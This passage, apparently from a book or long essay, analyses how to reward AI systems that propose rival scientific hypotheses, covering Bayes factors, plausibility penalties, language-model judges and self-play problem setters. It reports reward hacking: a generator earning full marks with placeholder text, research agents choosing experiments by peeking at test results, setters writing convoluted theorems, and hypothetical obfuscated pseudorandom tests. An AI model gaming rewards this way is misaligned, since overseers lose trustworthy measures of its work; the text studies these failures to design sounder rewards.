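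Relativity predicted 42.9 arcseconds, so the measurement differed from the prediction by 1.3 arcseconds, or 0.65 standard deviations. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.0 has a height of 0.199 at its centre. At 0.65 standard deviations from the centre, its height is 0.199 × e^(−0.65²/2), or about 0.16. This probability density, measured per arcsecond, is relativity's marginal likelihood because the theory has no free parameters to average over.

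The fudged theory needs a probability for every advance it could have produced. Jefferys and Berger give it a bell curve centred on zero, since Newton's law was well established and small departures were more believable than large ones. They set the standard deviation, here called the spread, at 50 arcseconds, because an effect that moved Mercury by as much as 100 arcseconds would have disturbed Venus, Earth and Mars enough for astronomers to notice.

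Measurement error widens this curve slightly, to a standard deviation of √(50² + 2²), or 50.04. Its height is 0.0080 at the centre and 0.0080 × e^(−41.6²/(2 × 50.04²)), or about 0.0056, at 41.6. The Bayes factor, calculated from the unrounded densities, is 28.6 in favour of relativity. Someone who thought the two theories equally probable before the measurement should now give relativity a probability of about 97%.

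The fudged theory loses despite fitting better. With the right ε it predicts 41.6 exactly, and its density at that setting is 0.199, somewhat higher than relativity's 0.16. It loses because other values of ε would have let it predict −30 or 90 just as easily, and the Bayes factor takes into account the many results that only the fudged theory could have accommodated. A survival reward would treat the two theories alike because neither was refuted.

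### Who sets the spread

Jefferys and Berger admit that their choice of 50 "seems rather arbitrary". Berger had already met this problem in Berger and Sellke (1987), which used a bell curve of this kind to compare a fixed hypothesis with an adjustable one and called the choice of its scale "particularly troubling". Repeating the Mercury calculation with other spreads shows why the choice is troubling. The right-hand column of the table shows the results if Poor had measured 48.9 instead, three standard deviations above relativity's prediction.

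| Spread of the fudged theory | Factor for relativity, measured 41.6 | Factor for relativity if the measurement were 48.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 17,000 | about 5,600 |
| 50 | 28.6 | 0.45 |
| 500 | about 203 | 2.8 |

A spread of 10 hurts the fudged theory by making an advance as large as 41.6 extremely unlikely, and a spread of 500 hurts it by putting most of its probability on advances in the hundreds. Relativity wins every time on the real measurement, and only the size of the penalty changes, but the spread decides the winner on the imaginary one. A factor of 0.45 favours the fudged theory by more than two to one, while a spread of 500 turns the same measurement into mild support for relativity, even though relativity's prediction missed by three standard deviations. An adjudicator who kept widening the spread could make almost any adjustable rival lose.

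Jefferys and Berger have a partial answer. They plot the factor for every possible spread and find that its minimum is 27.76, at a spread of about 41.6. They also show that, without assuming a bell curve, the factor stays at about 15 or above as long as advances and retreats of the same size are equally likely under the fudged theory and larger departures are never more likely than smaller ones. The curve of this kind most favourable to the fudged theory is nearly flat from −46 to 46, and it still puts half of its probability on retreats, which did not happen.

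This is a good argument for relativity, because an astronomer who disputes the 50 can't reverse the result by choosing another spread. But it depends on centring the curve at zero. A generator with access to the measurement could centre the curve on 41.6 and make it very narrow. The fudged theory's density would then approach 0.199, and the factor would fall to 0.81, slightly in the fudged theory's favour. Barnard's rival, that things had to turn out the way they did, is the most extreme case of fitting a theory to a known result.

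Astronomers had known about Mercury's unexplained motion for more than half a century when Einstein published his theory, so neither side predicted it before it was observed. LessWrong's *problem of old evidence* describes the puzzle this raises for Bayesians. If people were already certain of an observation, its probability was 100%, and it's unclear how it could support a new theory. Jefferys and Berger deal with this by asking what each theory would have implied to someone who had not seen the measurement. This is easy to answer for relativity, since Einstein had no quantity to adjust. With the fudged theory, someone has to reconstruct what they would have expected without the measurement, and a generator with a reward at stake would reconstruct expectations that favor its theory.

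### A score for predictions made in advance

When a hypothesis does come before the data, its marginal likelihood is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each result just before that result is observed. The bent-coin hypothesis first gives heads a probability of 1/2. After one head, large values of p are more likely, so the probability that the next toss is heads rises to 2/3. After further heads, it rises to 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6. Multiplying these five probabilities gives 1/6, the same number as the average over p.

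Because the marginal likelihood is a product, its logarithm is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the hypothesis gave to each result in turn. Statisticians call this sum a logarithmic score, and it is strictly proper, like the squared error used to compare AutoCog's theories. On five heads, the bent coin scores −1.79, the fair coin −3.47 and the two-headed coin 0.

The spread causes much less trouble in this setting. If the generator has to declare it before the experiment and receives the logarithmic score afterwards, a spread that is too narrow lowers its score a lot when the prediction is wrong, and one that is too wide lowers it a little every time, so the generator can't gain on average by declaring a spread it doesn't believe. This protection is lost if an adjudicator chooses the spread for the generator, or if the generator chooses it after the results are in.

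A hypothesis stated only in words has no marginal likelihood. "Something near the Sun is disturbing Mercury" doesn't give 41.6 arcseconds a probability until someone specifies how heavy the object might be and how far it might be from the Sun. In the greenhouse example, "several interacting stresses" doesn't give a probability that the fed plants will turn green. If the main hypothesis gives that result a probability of 90% and the generator sets the rival's probability for it at 50%, a green result favours the main hypothesis by 1.8 to one. If the adjudicator sets the rival's probability at 10% instead, the ratio is nine to one, although the rival's wording hasn't changed. The designer of a reward based on the marginal likelihood therefore has to decide who translates words into probabilities.

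### Murphy's Model Discovery Agent

One way to limit this discretion is to accept only hypotheses written as equations. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system, MDA, in which a language model only proposes equations. Ordinary numerical routines fit the equations to the data, compare them, choose the next experiment and make the predictions. The main experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the language model.

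MDA keeps a pool of candidate models. It chooses the experiment on which they disagree most, accounting for their weights, and then updates those weights. If the predictions are too far off, it prompts the language model for new candidates, usually showing it the current pool and where those models went wrong. Le Verrier faced the same kind of failed prediction with Uranus. MDA treats a repair like any other proposal, adding the new equations to the pool, where they have to outweigh the old ones.

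For some problems, MDA estimates the marginal likelihood directly by trying many settings of the adjustable quantities. For others it uses a quicker approximation called the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = N log(RSS/N) + C log N

N is the number of observations, C the number of adjustable quantities, and RSS the sum of the squared prediction errors, scaled by the expected noise. A lower BIC is better, and each model's weight is proportional to e^(−BIC/2). If an extra adjustable quantity doesn't improve the fit, it divides the model's weight by √N. With 25 observations, the weight is divided by 5, and the extra quantity makes up for that only if it reduces the squared error by at least 12%. This penalty is much milder than relativity's 28.6, and it doesn't depend on the spread.

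Murphy tested MDA on three sets of simulated problems:

- In ChemBench, the agent has to find the law that relates the speed of a chemical reaction to seven quantities, such as temperature and acidity. It starts with 3 measurements and chooses 22 more.
- In GlucoseBench, it has to predict the blood sugar of 30 virtual diabetic patients after new combinations of meals and insulin, having chosen four of its six experiments on each patient.
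- In NeuronBench, it has to predict how six unusual nerve cells respond to electric currents, after ten recordings from each.

MDA predicted the results of new experiments more accurately than the alternatives on all three, or matched their accuracy with fewer experiments. One alternative was to ask the language model to predict results directly from the data. In one version of that comparison, the language model received the same measurements MDA had chosen, so worse experiments can't explain its larger errors. The ChemBench comparison covers only 115 of 171 attempted runs, because Murphy left out those in which the main competing system couldn't be scored at every stage.

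Three ChemBench laws that Murphy shows, each after 15 measurements, illustrate what the weighing achieves. MDA recovered the exact form of the simplest law. For a more complicated one, it found the true law multiplied by three unnecessary factors. The penalty was evidently too weak to remove them, but MDA still predicted well enough to pass the benchmark's accuracy test. For the third, it chose a law of the wrong form and failed the test, while a competing system passed with a formula that included several irrelevant quantities.

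Real nerve cells are somewhat random, because the channels in their membranes open and close by chance, and Murphy built this into the simulation. Models that hedged by allowing for chance predicted better than models that gave one definite course for each cell. On one cell, the error was 0.38 for a model that allowed for chance and 7.41 for a definite model. The definite models ruled out things that the cells actually did, so Popper's preference for the theory that forbids more would have favored the wrong models. Among the models that allowed for chance, both the full estimate of the marginal likelihood and the BIC worked well.

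*Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a later system with the same division of labour. Across four benchmarks, it predicted more accurately than both language models working from the data alone and other scientific agents, and it more often found the exact form of the law. Neither system trained its language model to propose equations that receive a high weight, so neither system's results show how reliable this kind of score would be if the generator learned to exploit it.

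Such a generator would probably start with the ranges that the full estimate needs for each adjustable quantity. MDA treats every value in a range as equally likely beforehand. The language model often proposes these ranges along with the equations, when it may already have seen the data. Murphy warns that "narrowing bounds around a fit can inflate evidence" and that the resulting weights are not true Bayes factors.

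Mercury's perihelion shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a generator assigns the fudged theory a range of possible advances from 0 to 100 arcseconds. The theory's density at the measured 41.6 is then 0.01, and the evidence favors relativity by 16 to one. If the generator uses the measurement to narrow the range to between 40.0 and 43.2, the density rises to 0.18 and the evidence slightly favors the fudged theory, even though the equation, the data and the quality of the fit are unchanged.

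Murphy notes that checking whether every range is finite would not catch this. The BIC avoids the problem in this form because it ignores the width of the range, although the range still limits which values the fitting routine can try. Murphy suggests that designers of future versions either fix the ranges before the experiment, based on the physical meaning of each quantity, or score a newly proposed range only on data collected afterwards. Under the second rule, Hall could have chosen any exponent to fit Mercury, but his score would have counted only later data, starting with data on the Moon.

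## Who judges whether a rival is plausible

A designer can fix the range for Hall's exponent in advance because his law is an equation. Many rival hypotheses are only sentences, so a designer who wants to discourage far-fetched ones may simply ask an adjudicator how plausible each one is and deduct points for a low answer. With this prior-plausibility penalty, the generator receives

reward = survival + λ log p(R)

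Survival is 0 if the test refutes the rival R and 1 otherwise. Before the test, the adjudicator judges p(R), the probability that R is true. The designer chooses λ, a positive number that sets the size of the penalty. The natural logarithm of p(R) is 0 when p(R) is 1 and falls without limit as p(R) approaches 0.

### Ad hoc rivals lose and vague ones win

In the greenhouse, the generator proposed that overwatering had damaged the roots, then patched this rival by adding that the fertiliser contained something that revived them. A patched rival is true only if every part of it is true, so each addition multiplies p(R) by the probability of that addition given the rest. If an addition has a 1 in 20 chance of being true, it lowers the generator's reward by λ × ln 20, which is 0.30 when λ is 0.1.

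The table gives average rewards for this rival and two others, assuming that any patch makes overwatering impossible to refute and that each further addition also has a 1 in 20 chance.

| Rival | Prior probability | Chance of surviving | Reward at λ = 0.1 | Reward at λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwatering, unpatched | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.14 | −0.18 |
| Overwatering with one addition | 0.01 | 1 | 0.54 | −0.38 |
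| Overwatering with three additions | 0.000025 | 1 | −0.06 | −2.18 |
| A more specific rival | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
| "Some unmeasured factor matters" | 0.9 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The penalty does discourage elaborate ad hoc rivals. At λ = 0.1, a single convenient addition still raises the expected reward after the penalty, because it adds 0.30 to the penalty and 0.7 to the chance of surviving, but three additions lower it. When λ is above about 0.23, even one addition lowers it.

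But the vague rival easily beats the specific one at both settings, and a larger λ increases its lead. If a rival R implies a weaker claim, the weaker claim is true whenever R is, so it is at least as probable. It is also at least as likely to survive, so both parts of the reward favour weaker claims, whatever the value of λ. A claim that is bound to be true gets the highest possible score, 1 + λ log 1 = 1.

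### Popper's argument and the Bayesian reply

Popper preferred improbable theories because of the same inequality. "Something is infecting the plants" is more probable than "a virus carried by whitefly is infecting the plants", but it is less useful to a grower deciding where to look. Anyone who wanted only probable theories would do best to say almost nothing, and a penalty based on p(R) gives the generator the same incentive.

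Bayesians can accept the arithmetic but reject the conclusion. They use probability to decide how strongly to believe a hypothesis, which is a separate question from whether it is worth testing. They judge how well a test supports a hypothesis by how much the result raises its probability. "Some unmeasured factor matters" starts at 0.9, so a result can multiply its probability by at most 1.11. The specific rival starts at 0.05, so a result could multiply its probability by up to 20.

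They can also point out that the inequality applies only when one hypothesis implies the other. "Gravity weakens with a power of distance somewhere near 2" includes Newton's law as a special case, so it can't be less probable. But an astronomer choosing between Newton and Hall compares an exponent of exactly 2 with one slightly above 2. These exclude each other, so she can consistently give Newton's more precise law the higher probability.

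This reply seems right, but it doesn't rescue the penalty. By Bayes' rule, a hypothesis's probability after the test depends on its prior probability and on the probability it gave to the observed result:

log p(R given the result) = log p(R) + log p(result given R) − log p(result)

The reward formula contains log p(R), but it has survival in place of the probability of the result, the term in Bayes' rule that would have penalized a vague rival.

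A designer can restore the advantage of informative rivals by using the logarithmic score instead of survival, though the penalty can still reverse the result. Suppose a test has ten possible outcomes. The specific rival correctly gives one of them a 30% chance and divides the other 70% evenly among the rest. The vague rival gives each outcome 10%. Without a penalty, the specific rival wins, with an average score of −2.15 against −2.30. With the penalty's weight, λ, at 0.1, the scores become −2.45 and −2.31, and the vague rival wins again. In this example, the designer would have to keep λ below about 0.05.

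A plausibility penalty therefore needs a separate requirement of predictive content, and the penalty has to be small compared with that requirement. An entry rule that every rival must rule out some result is too weak, as the urn contract showed. The designer would need to collect a probability for each possible result and score it, and somebody would still have to supply p(R).

### Experts rating hypotheses about their own papers

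Human experts are the obvious judges, and a large survey shows how they judge hypotheses written by machines. For *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A language model extracted each paper's research puzzle and its background, leaving out the paper's own hypotheses. Twenty-six models then proposed hypotheses from that material alone.

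Each author received five clearly different hypotheses about their own paper and rated each one's novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, as well as their own willingness to adopt it. The survey produced 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists, who knew the subject about as well as anyone could.

The authors rated hypotheses that resembled their own as more probable but less novel. Bao and colleagues measured resemblance with a standard text-similarity score. When that score was 0.1 higher, judged probability was about a third of a point higher on a scale from 1 to 9, and judged novelty was lower by about the same amount. This may reflect prejudice, but the authors had already studied the question, so hypotheses close to theirs may really have been more likely to be true.

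The person who knows most about a subject is often the person who proposed the main hypothesis. If that person supplies p(R), the generator can reduce the penalty on its rival by making the rival resemble the main hypothesis. This is a problem because a rival is supposed to differ from the main hypothesis.

Asking experts about probability is at least safer than asking which hypotheses they like. Senior scientists in the survey were less willing to adopt the machine-generated hypotheses, but seniority had no clear effect on their quality ratings.

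Experts also disagree with one another. Bao and colleagues compared 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences in pairs and checked whether a second reviewer preferred the same submission as the first. The reviewers agreed 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Judging finished papers is a different task from judging hypotheses, so this is only a rough guide, but one expert's estimate of p(R) is probably noisy.

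### Language models as judges

Experts are also too slow and expensive to rate the thousands of rivals that a generator writes during training, so a designer would probably use a language model. Bao and colleagues gave the human authors' instructions and rating scale to Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which searches the literature before it answers. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the authors' ratings on any quality tested. At 0.35, one set of ratings accounts for about 12% of the variation in the other.

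The models did best on probability, the rating the penalty depends on. But they rated nearly everything slightly above the middle of the scale, and telling them to use extreme ratings made little difference. A penalty based on these ratings would be almost the same for every rival, so it would discourage very little. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

An adjudicator also has to decide whether an experiment could test the rival. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, examined a similar judgement in machine-learning research. They created 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to a leading conference between 2022 and 2026 by removing the results and keeping the hypothesis and planned experiments. Reviewers of the full papers had rated 641 high for soundness and 458 low. Ho and colleagues then asked 12 models whether each proposal was sound.

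With an ordinary prompt, the models approved an average of 74.0% of the low-rated proposals and 91.8% of the high-rated ones. A stricter prompt, which told them to assume that a proposal was unsound unless it was clearly strong, reduced approval of the low-rated proposals to 19.9%, but also reduced approval of the high-rated ones to 36.2%. GPT-5.4 was the best of the 12 models with the ordinary prompt but rejected every proposal with the strict one. Claude Opus 4.6 improved with the strict prompt, so the right wording depends on the model.

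This comparison could be unfair because the reviewers, unlike the models, had seen the results. Ho and colleagues therefore had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals without the results. The models still approved 64.8% of those that the researchers considered unsound. GPT-5.4 caught obvious faults but mostly missed subtler ones. Its approval rate fell from 77% to 1% when Ho and colleagues paired 100 good proposals with experiments that plainly didn't fit the hypothesis.

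Training a generator on such a judge's verdicts would reward it for producing subtle faults. If nine out of ten of its rivals were unsound, only about 12% of those the judge approved would be sound, at the average rates with the ordinary prompt. The strict prompt would raise this to about 17% but reject nearly two-thirds of the sound rivals.

### A reward model trained on expert ratings

Designers can also train a judge to imitate experts. Bao and colleagues did this with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, using pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated. The model scores each hypothesis, and training widens the gap between two scores when the scientist clearly preferred one hypothesis. Such a model is called a reward model because developers usually use its scores as rewards when training other models.

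On pairs kept out of training, the biology version picked the hypothesis that the expert considered more probable 67% of the time. It scored 69% for novelty and 62% for feasibility. On the same three measures, the social-science version scored 67%, 64% and 62%, and the best existing reward model scored 55%, 49% and 53%.

The gain from training is smaller when the baseline is a judge that compares hypotheses directly. When Bao and colleagues asked o4-mini Deep Research which of two hypotheses was better, instead of having it mark each one separately, it scored 61% for probability, 61% for novelty and 59% for feasibility. On probability, training gained about 6 percentage points over this judge, compared with 12 over the best existing reward model. The comparison is rough because the trained models' figures are for single fields. The trained model also gives stable scores, whereas the judges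 that compared hypotheses directly changed their answers when the question was reworded.

A score that agrees with an expert on two pairs out of three could be useful for sorting a long list of rivals, but it is riskier as a reward. The hypotheses in the survey came from models that were not rewarded for high ratings, and Bao and colleagues do not report training a generator against their reward model. A generator trained that way would learn to produce hypotheses that the reward model overrates. These could easily include vague hypotheses, since an expert is correct to rate a vague claim as probable.

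### The judge that finished the generator's idea

Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a generator against a language-model judge in *Debate as Reward*, and they describe what went wrong. The generator received a research question taken from a published paper and had to propose a method for answering it. The judge saw the question, the proposal and the paper's abstract, and gave a reward of 1 if the proposal matched the paper's main method and 0 otherwise. This rewards rediscovering a known idea, so it bears on survival rewards only by analogy.

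The average reward stayed near zero for about six passes through the training questions, then rose sharply and was close to 1.0 by the eleventh. The generator had stopped proposing ideas and instead wrote a placeholder such as "your answer here". The judge was given the abstract and tended to complete unfinished text, so it filled in the missing idea while reasoning about the proposal. It then compared its own idea with the abstract, found a good match and awarded the point.

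Salimi and colleagues found the exploit by reading proposals that had earned full marks. The reward curve alone would have looked like success. They fixed the problem by changing the judge, whose later instructions prohibit it from writing its own idea when it receives a placeholder. They had also seen the generator earn points with very long proposals and with vague, generic ones.

A judge of rival hypotheses could make the same mistake without any placeholder. Given the hypothesis that "several interacting stresses" are yellowing the leaves, it may fill in drought and root damage, work out how they would interact, and rate that more detailed story instead. The generator would then receive credit for details that the judge supplied. Asking the judge to quote the words that state each prediction, and to give no credit for a prediction it can't quote, should make this mistake less likely.

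Salimi and colleagues tried more than 50 prompting strategies. Their final judge consists of two analysts that debate whether the proposal matches the paper and an evaluator that decides. All three are copies of the same model. On 177 examples labelled by seven experts, every proposal this judge approved was a real match, whereas 15% of those approved by a single judge were not. However, the final judge approved only 30% of the real matches.

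The judge's perfect record is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because the researchers had used the same 177 examples to refine it. Judging by the published figures, it also approved only about 17 proposals in each run. A judge that wrongly approved 10% of the proposals it accepted would still get 17 in a row right about one time in six. A version with three analysts instead of two made some false approvals, and part of the difference between the two versions may be luck.

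The generator does seem to have learned something from the repaired reward. Experts rated ideas for 30 open research questions without knowing their source. They gave the trained model's ideas 3.43 out of 5 for novelty, compared with 2.83 before training, and rated them more likely to work but slightly less feasible. The trained model had an advantage, because it wrote ten ideas for each question and submitted the one it rated most novel.

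### Counting bits

A designer who distrusts every judge could calculate p(R) instead. One way is to count the bits (binary digits) it takes to write the rival down in some fixed language. If that number is L, the designer sets p(R) to 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the rival's prior probability. Ad hoc additions then lower the prior automatically, because they take more bits to write. The deduction for each line of code in *AUTO-PSYCH* is a simple version of this.

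A vague claim such as "some unmeasured factor matters" does very well under a rule that favors short hypotheses, since it is only four words long. The usual remedy, minimum description length, adds to the rival's length the number of bits needed to record the results using its predictions. A result to which the rival gave probability q takes log₂(1/q) bits, so a rival that predicts badly makes the record longer.

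In the ten-outcome test, a rival that spreads its probability evenly needs 3.32 bits for each result. Suppose a more specific rival gives 80% to one outcome in each test and is right 80% of the time. It needs about 1.36 bits per result on average, or 1.97 fewer. If the specific rival takes 40 more bits to state, its total falls below the vague rival's after about 21 tests. With only one or two tests, the vague rival would usually have the lower total.

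The result also depends on the language. A language with a single short symbol for "a substance that revives damaged roots" makes the greenhouse patch short to state. The choice of language matters little for long records, but rivals are short and are subject to few tests, so whoever chooses the language considerably influences which rivals look plausible.

### Letting the generator judge itself

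The generator has probably analyzed its rival more than anyone else has, so a designer might ask it for p(R). Under the formula above, it would have an incentive to answer 1, because that removes the penalty. A proper scoring rule would normally encourage an honest answer, but it needs a known outcome to score against, and the experiment doesn't reveal whether the rival is true. The designer can therefore score the generator's forecasts of the experiment's result, but not its estimate of p(R).

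In some existing systems, a model already judges its own side's work. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied two programs that carry out machine-learning research from the first idea to the finished paper, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Machine-learning researchers divide their data into a training set for building a model, a validation set for choosing between versions, and a test set for one final check. If they choose the version that does best on the test set, the check no longer shows how well the model would do on new data.

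In both programs, the component that chooses which experiment to pursue or report had access to the test results. To find out whether it used them, Luo and colleagues gathered sets of five experiments that ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test data. They then reversed the order of the test results, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result, and had each program choose again.

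| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, test results reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original | The AI Scientist v2, test results reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 chose the weakest experiment about half the time when that experiment had the best test result, and never when it didn't. Nobody had trained either program to cheat. The component that makes the choice used information that the designers should not have given it.

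The same arrangement would undermine a survival reward. Suppose each of a generator's rivals has a 30% chance of surviving. If the generator can test five independently and submit one that survived, its chance of having a survivor rises to 83%. A plausibility judge that can see the result is just as unreliable, because p(R) is supposed to be the rival's probability before the test. After the fed plants have turned green, a story that explains why will seem more plausible than it did before.

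### The cost to surprising truths

Even an honest adjudicator with no access to the result would discourage some true rivals. Suppose a generator has good evidence for a hypothesis, but the adjudicator gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. At λ = 0.1, the generator earns 1 − 0.69 = 0.31 if the rival survives, compared with 0.99 for "some unmeasured factor matters". The penalty is largest when the generator knows something the adjudicator doesn't, which is when its rival would be most useful. A hypothesis added to a theory in trouble can be true, as the existence of Neptune was.

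The survey suggests that experts would also be cautious if they chose rivals directly. A one-point rise in judged probability increased a scientist's willingness to adopt a hypothesis by 0.31 points, while a one-point rise in novelty increased it by 0.12. The preference for probable hypotheses was strongest in biology and medicine, which Bao and colleagues suggest is because failed experiments cost more there. Since a laboratory can't test everything, that is a sensible reason to consider plausibility when choosing which rivals to test, but a much weaker reason to reduce the reward for a rival that has already been tested and has predicted the result.

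A designer could instead ask the adjudicator to forecast the experiment's result, and then reward the generator for forecasting it better:

reward = log (rival's probability for the result ÷ adjudicator's probability for the result)

Suppose the adjudicator gives an outcome a 5% chance and the rival gives it 60%. The generator earns ln 12, or 2.48, if the outcome occurs and loses 0.87 if it doesn't. If the rival's 60% is correct, the generator gains 1.1 on average. If the adjudicator's 5% is correct, it loses 0.7. The generator earns nothing for a rival that repeats the adjudicator's forecast or is too vague to add anything to it, and it earns the most for a surprising rival that turns out to be right.

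This reward resembles Barreras and Riascos's contract without the bonus. Another advantage over the plausibility penalty is that the experiment shows how good the adjudicator's forecast was, so the designer can score the adjudicator too. The designer can score p(R) only after learning whether the rival is true. But the generator can also profit from an adjudicator's ignorance of trivial things, such as a faulty thermometer, so the designer still has to check that the forecast depends on the rival hypothesis.

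### Keeping proposer, judge and experimenter apart

These failures are a reason to have different people or systems generate the rival, judge its plausibility and run the experiments. A generator that judges its own rival can declare it certain. If it also runs the experiments, it can test several rivals and submit one that survived. An experimenter who judges plausibility after seeing the result can't give a true prior probability.

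The generator, judge and experimenter can't work in complete isolation, because the experimenter has to read the rival to choose a test that might refute it. The order in which they learn things is what matters. The generator would first submit its rival with a forecast for each possible result. The judge would record its opinion before anyone ran the test, and the experimenter would report every run, including failed ones. None of the three should receive more reward because the rival survived.

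Using separate copies of one model achieves only part of this. Each copy can work without seeing the others' information, but they all learned from the same text and are likely to share its gaps. Bao and colleagues found that every model they tested proposed null hypotheses (claims that one thing has no effect on another) less often than the human authors did. They suspect this is because journals rarely publish such results. In the greenhouse, "Nitrogen makes no difference" is an excellent rival because it is precise and easy to refute. If a model seldom proposes it, a copy acting as judge may underrate it for the same reason, though the survey didn't test this.

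Separation is also hard to verify from the finished work. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to detect four kinds of research fault, including choosing experiments by their test results. Half of the projects it checked contained the fault. The model was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it could read only the final paper, and 74% of the time when it could also read the program's logs and code. Even with the logs and code, it missed 22% of the faulty projects and wrongly flagged 30% of the others, even though nobody had trained the programs that produced the logs to deceive an auditor.

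## Problem-setters rewarded for being too hard

Nobody appears to have trained a generator of rival hypotheses on survival alone, but researchers have trained models under a similar incentive. In self-play training, one model sets problems and another tries to solve them. If the setter is rewarded more when the solver fails, it can guarantee that failure by setting an unsolvable problem. A generator that is rewarded more when a tester fails to refute its rival hypothesis can likewise guarantee that failure by proposing an irrefutable one. These experiments bear on rival hypotheses only by analogy, and the analogy has a serious limit, because a hypothesis can also survive every test by being true.

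### Mazes with no way out

In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) studied programs that build a learner's training environments. Their learner had to find a goal on a grid while seeing only a small part of the grid. Another model, the adversary, placed the learner, the goal and then blocks one at a time. Some earlier methods had rewarded an adversary when the learner scored low. An adversary can guarantee the lowest score by walling off the goal, but then the learner has nothing to learn from.

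The remedy, called PAIRED, adds a second learner, the antagonist. The adversary's reward is the antagonist's best score on a maze minus the first learner's average score on it. If those scores are 0.9 and 0.3, the adversary earns 0.6. It earns nothing if it walls off the goal, because both learners score 0, and almost nothing if both solve the maze easily. Faster solutions score higher, so the gap tends to be largest on the easiest maze that the first learner still fails. As that learner improves, the adversary has to build harder mazes.

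Dennis and colleagues then tested the learners on mazes designed by people, with ten attempts by each of five trained learners per method.

| How the training mazes were made | Success on "Labyrinth" | Success on "Maze" |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks placed at random | 0% | 0% |
| Adversary rewarded for the learner's failure | 10% | 0% |
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |

These percentages are rough because each method had only five learners, but the gap is large. The incentive shows more directly in a separate experiment, where an adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. The researchers limited the adversary's strength for the first 300 rounds. Once they removed the limit, the adversary rewarded for the robot's failure drove its score to zero for the rest of training, while the PAIRED adversary kept the task feasible.

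### Gaps that teach nothing

PAIRED's reward approximates regret, the difference between the best achievable score and the learner's own. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) later showed that regret can be high even when the learner has nothing left to learn. Its example is a T-shaped maze with the goal at one end of the crossbar, where the learner cannot see which end has the goal. A correct turn scores 1 and a wrong one −1, so guessing averages 0 and the regret is 1. Ordinary mazes in the example have a regret of at most 0.9. An adversary that maximises regret will therefore keep choosing the T-shaped mazes, on which the learner can never improve, and neglect the ordinary ones. The paper's remedy is to fix the learner's behaviour on the mazes with the highest regret, then repeat the process on the rest.

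Regret is also hard to measure, because the best achievable score is usually unknown. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) examined two common estimates of regret in a simulated robot-navigation task. The estimates followed the learner's success rate more closely than its regret, so training systems often chose levels the learner had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues proposed scoring each level by p(1 − p), where p is the learner's success rate. This score is 0 for a level the learner always or never solves and peaks at 0.25 for one it solves half the time. Training on high-scoring levels beat the existing methods in four sets of tasks, and *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) describes the score as a prevailing alternative to regret.

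### Language models that set problems

Systems that train language models by self-play often use a similar rule. *CompassPlay* (2026) gives the common version, in which the setter earns 1 − s if the solve rate s (the share of the solver's attempts that succeed) is strictly between 0 and 1. The setter therefore earns more for harder problems, as long as the solver succeeds at least once.

With eight attempts per problem, the setter's average reward is 1 − p − (1 − p)⁸, where p is the solver's true chance of success. This is 0.47 when p is 10%, 0.65 when p is 26% and 0.50 when p is 50%. The setter's average reward is highest for problems that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time.

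Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, used a stricter version to train a model that both inserts bugs into software and repairs them. The model loses 1 point for a bug that fails validity checks and 0.8 points for a valid bug with a solve rate of 0 or 1. Otherwise it earns 1 − 1.8s, where s is the solve rate. The average reward also peaks when each repair attempt has about a 26% chance of success, and Wei and colleagues put the best target at around 20%.

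They then worked out how a clever setter could exploit such a reward. It could write a test that ignores the repair and passes at random, with whatever probability earns the most reward. If the designers required tests to give consistent results, the setter could compute a pseudorandom verdict from the text of the repair, so that each repair always got the same verdict but different repairs got unrelated ones. If the designers kept the tests fixed, the setter could hide the random failure in the program and scramble the code so that nobody could find it. A setter with less freedom could choose one kind of problem, such as long multiplication, and keep adding digits until the solve rate earned the most reward. The solver would then get better at multiplication but learn little else.

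Wei and colleagues present these strategies as theoretical. In their experiments, the solve-rate reward had little effect. Training was almost as good when the setter was rewarded only for passing the validity checks, perhaps because eight attempts give a noisy estimate of difficulty. They recommend basing problems on real code and stopping self-play before the setter drifts far from its instructions.

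In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) observed a setter exploiting its reward. The setter wrote theorems for a solver to prove, and a program checked the proofs. The setter got no reward for theorems that the solver never proved or for the easiest 30% in each batch. Even so, over a long training run, more than 80% of its theorems came to have conclusions of the form "A or B", which were often long and convoluted. These theorems were hard enough to earn a reward but didn't help the solver with the 3,323 target problems.

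Joining claims with "or" also makes a rival hypothesis harder to refute, since the result permits everything that either claim permits. But the setter was probably rewarded for these theorems because they were awkward to prove. Either way, refusing to reward impossible problems did not stop the setter from writing useless ones.

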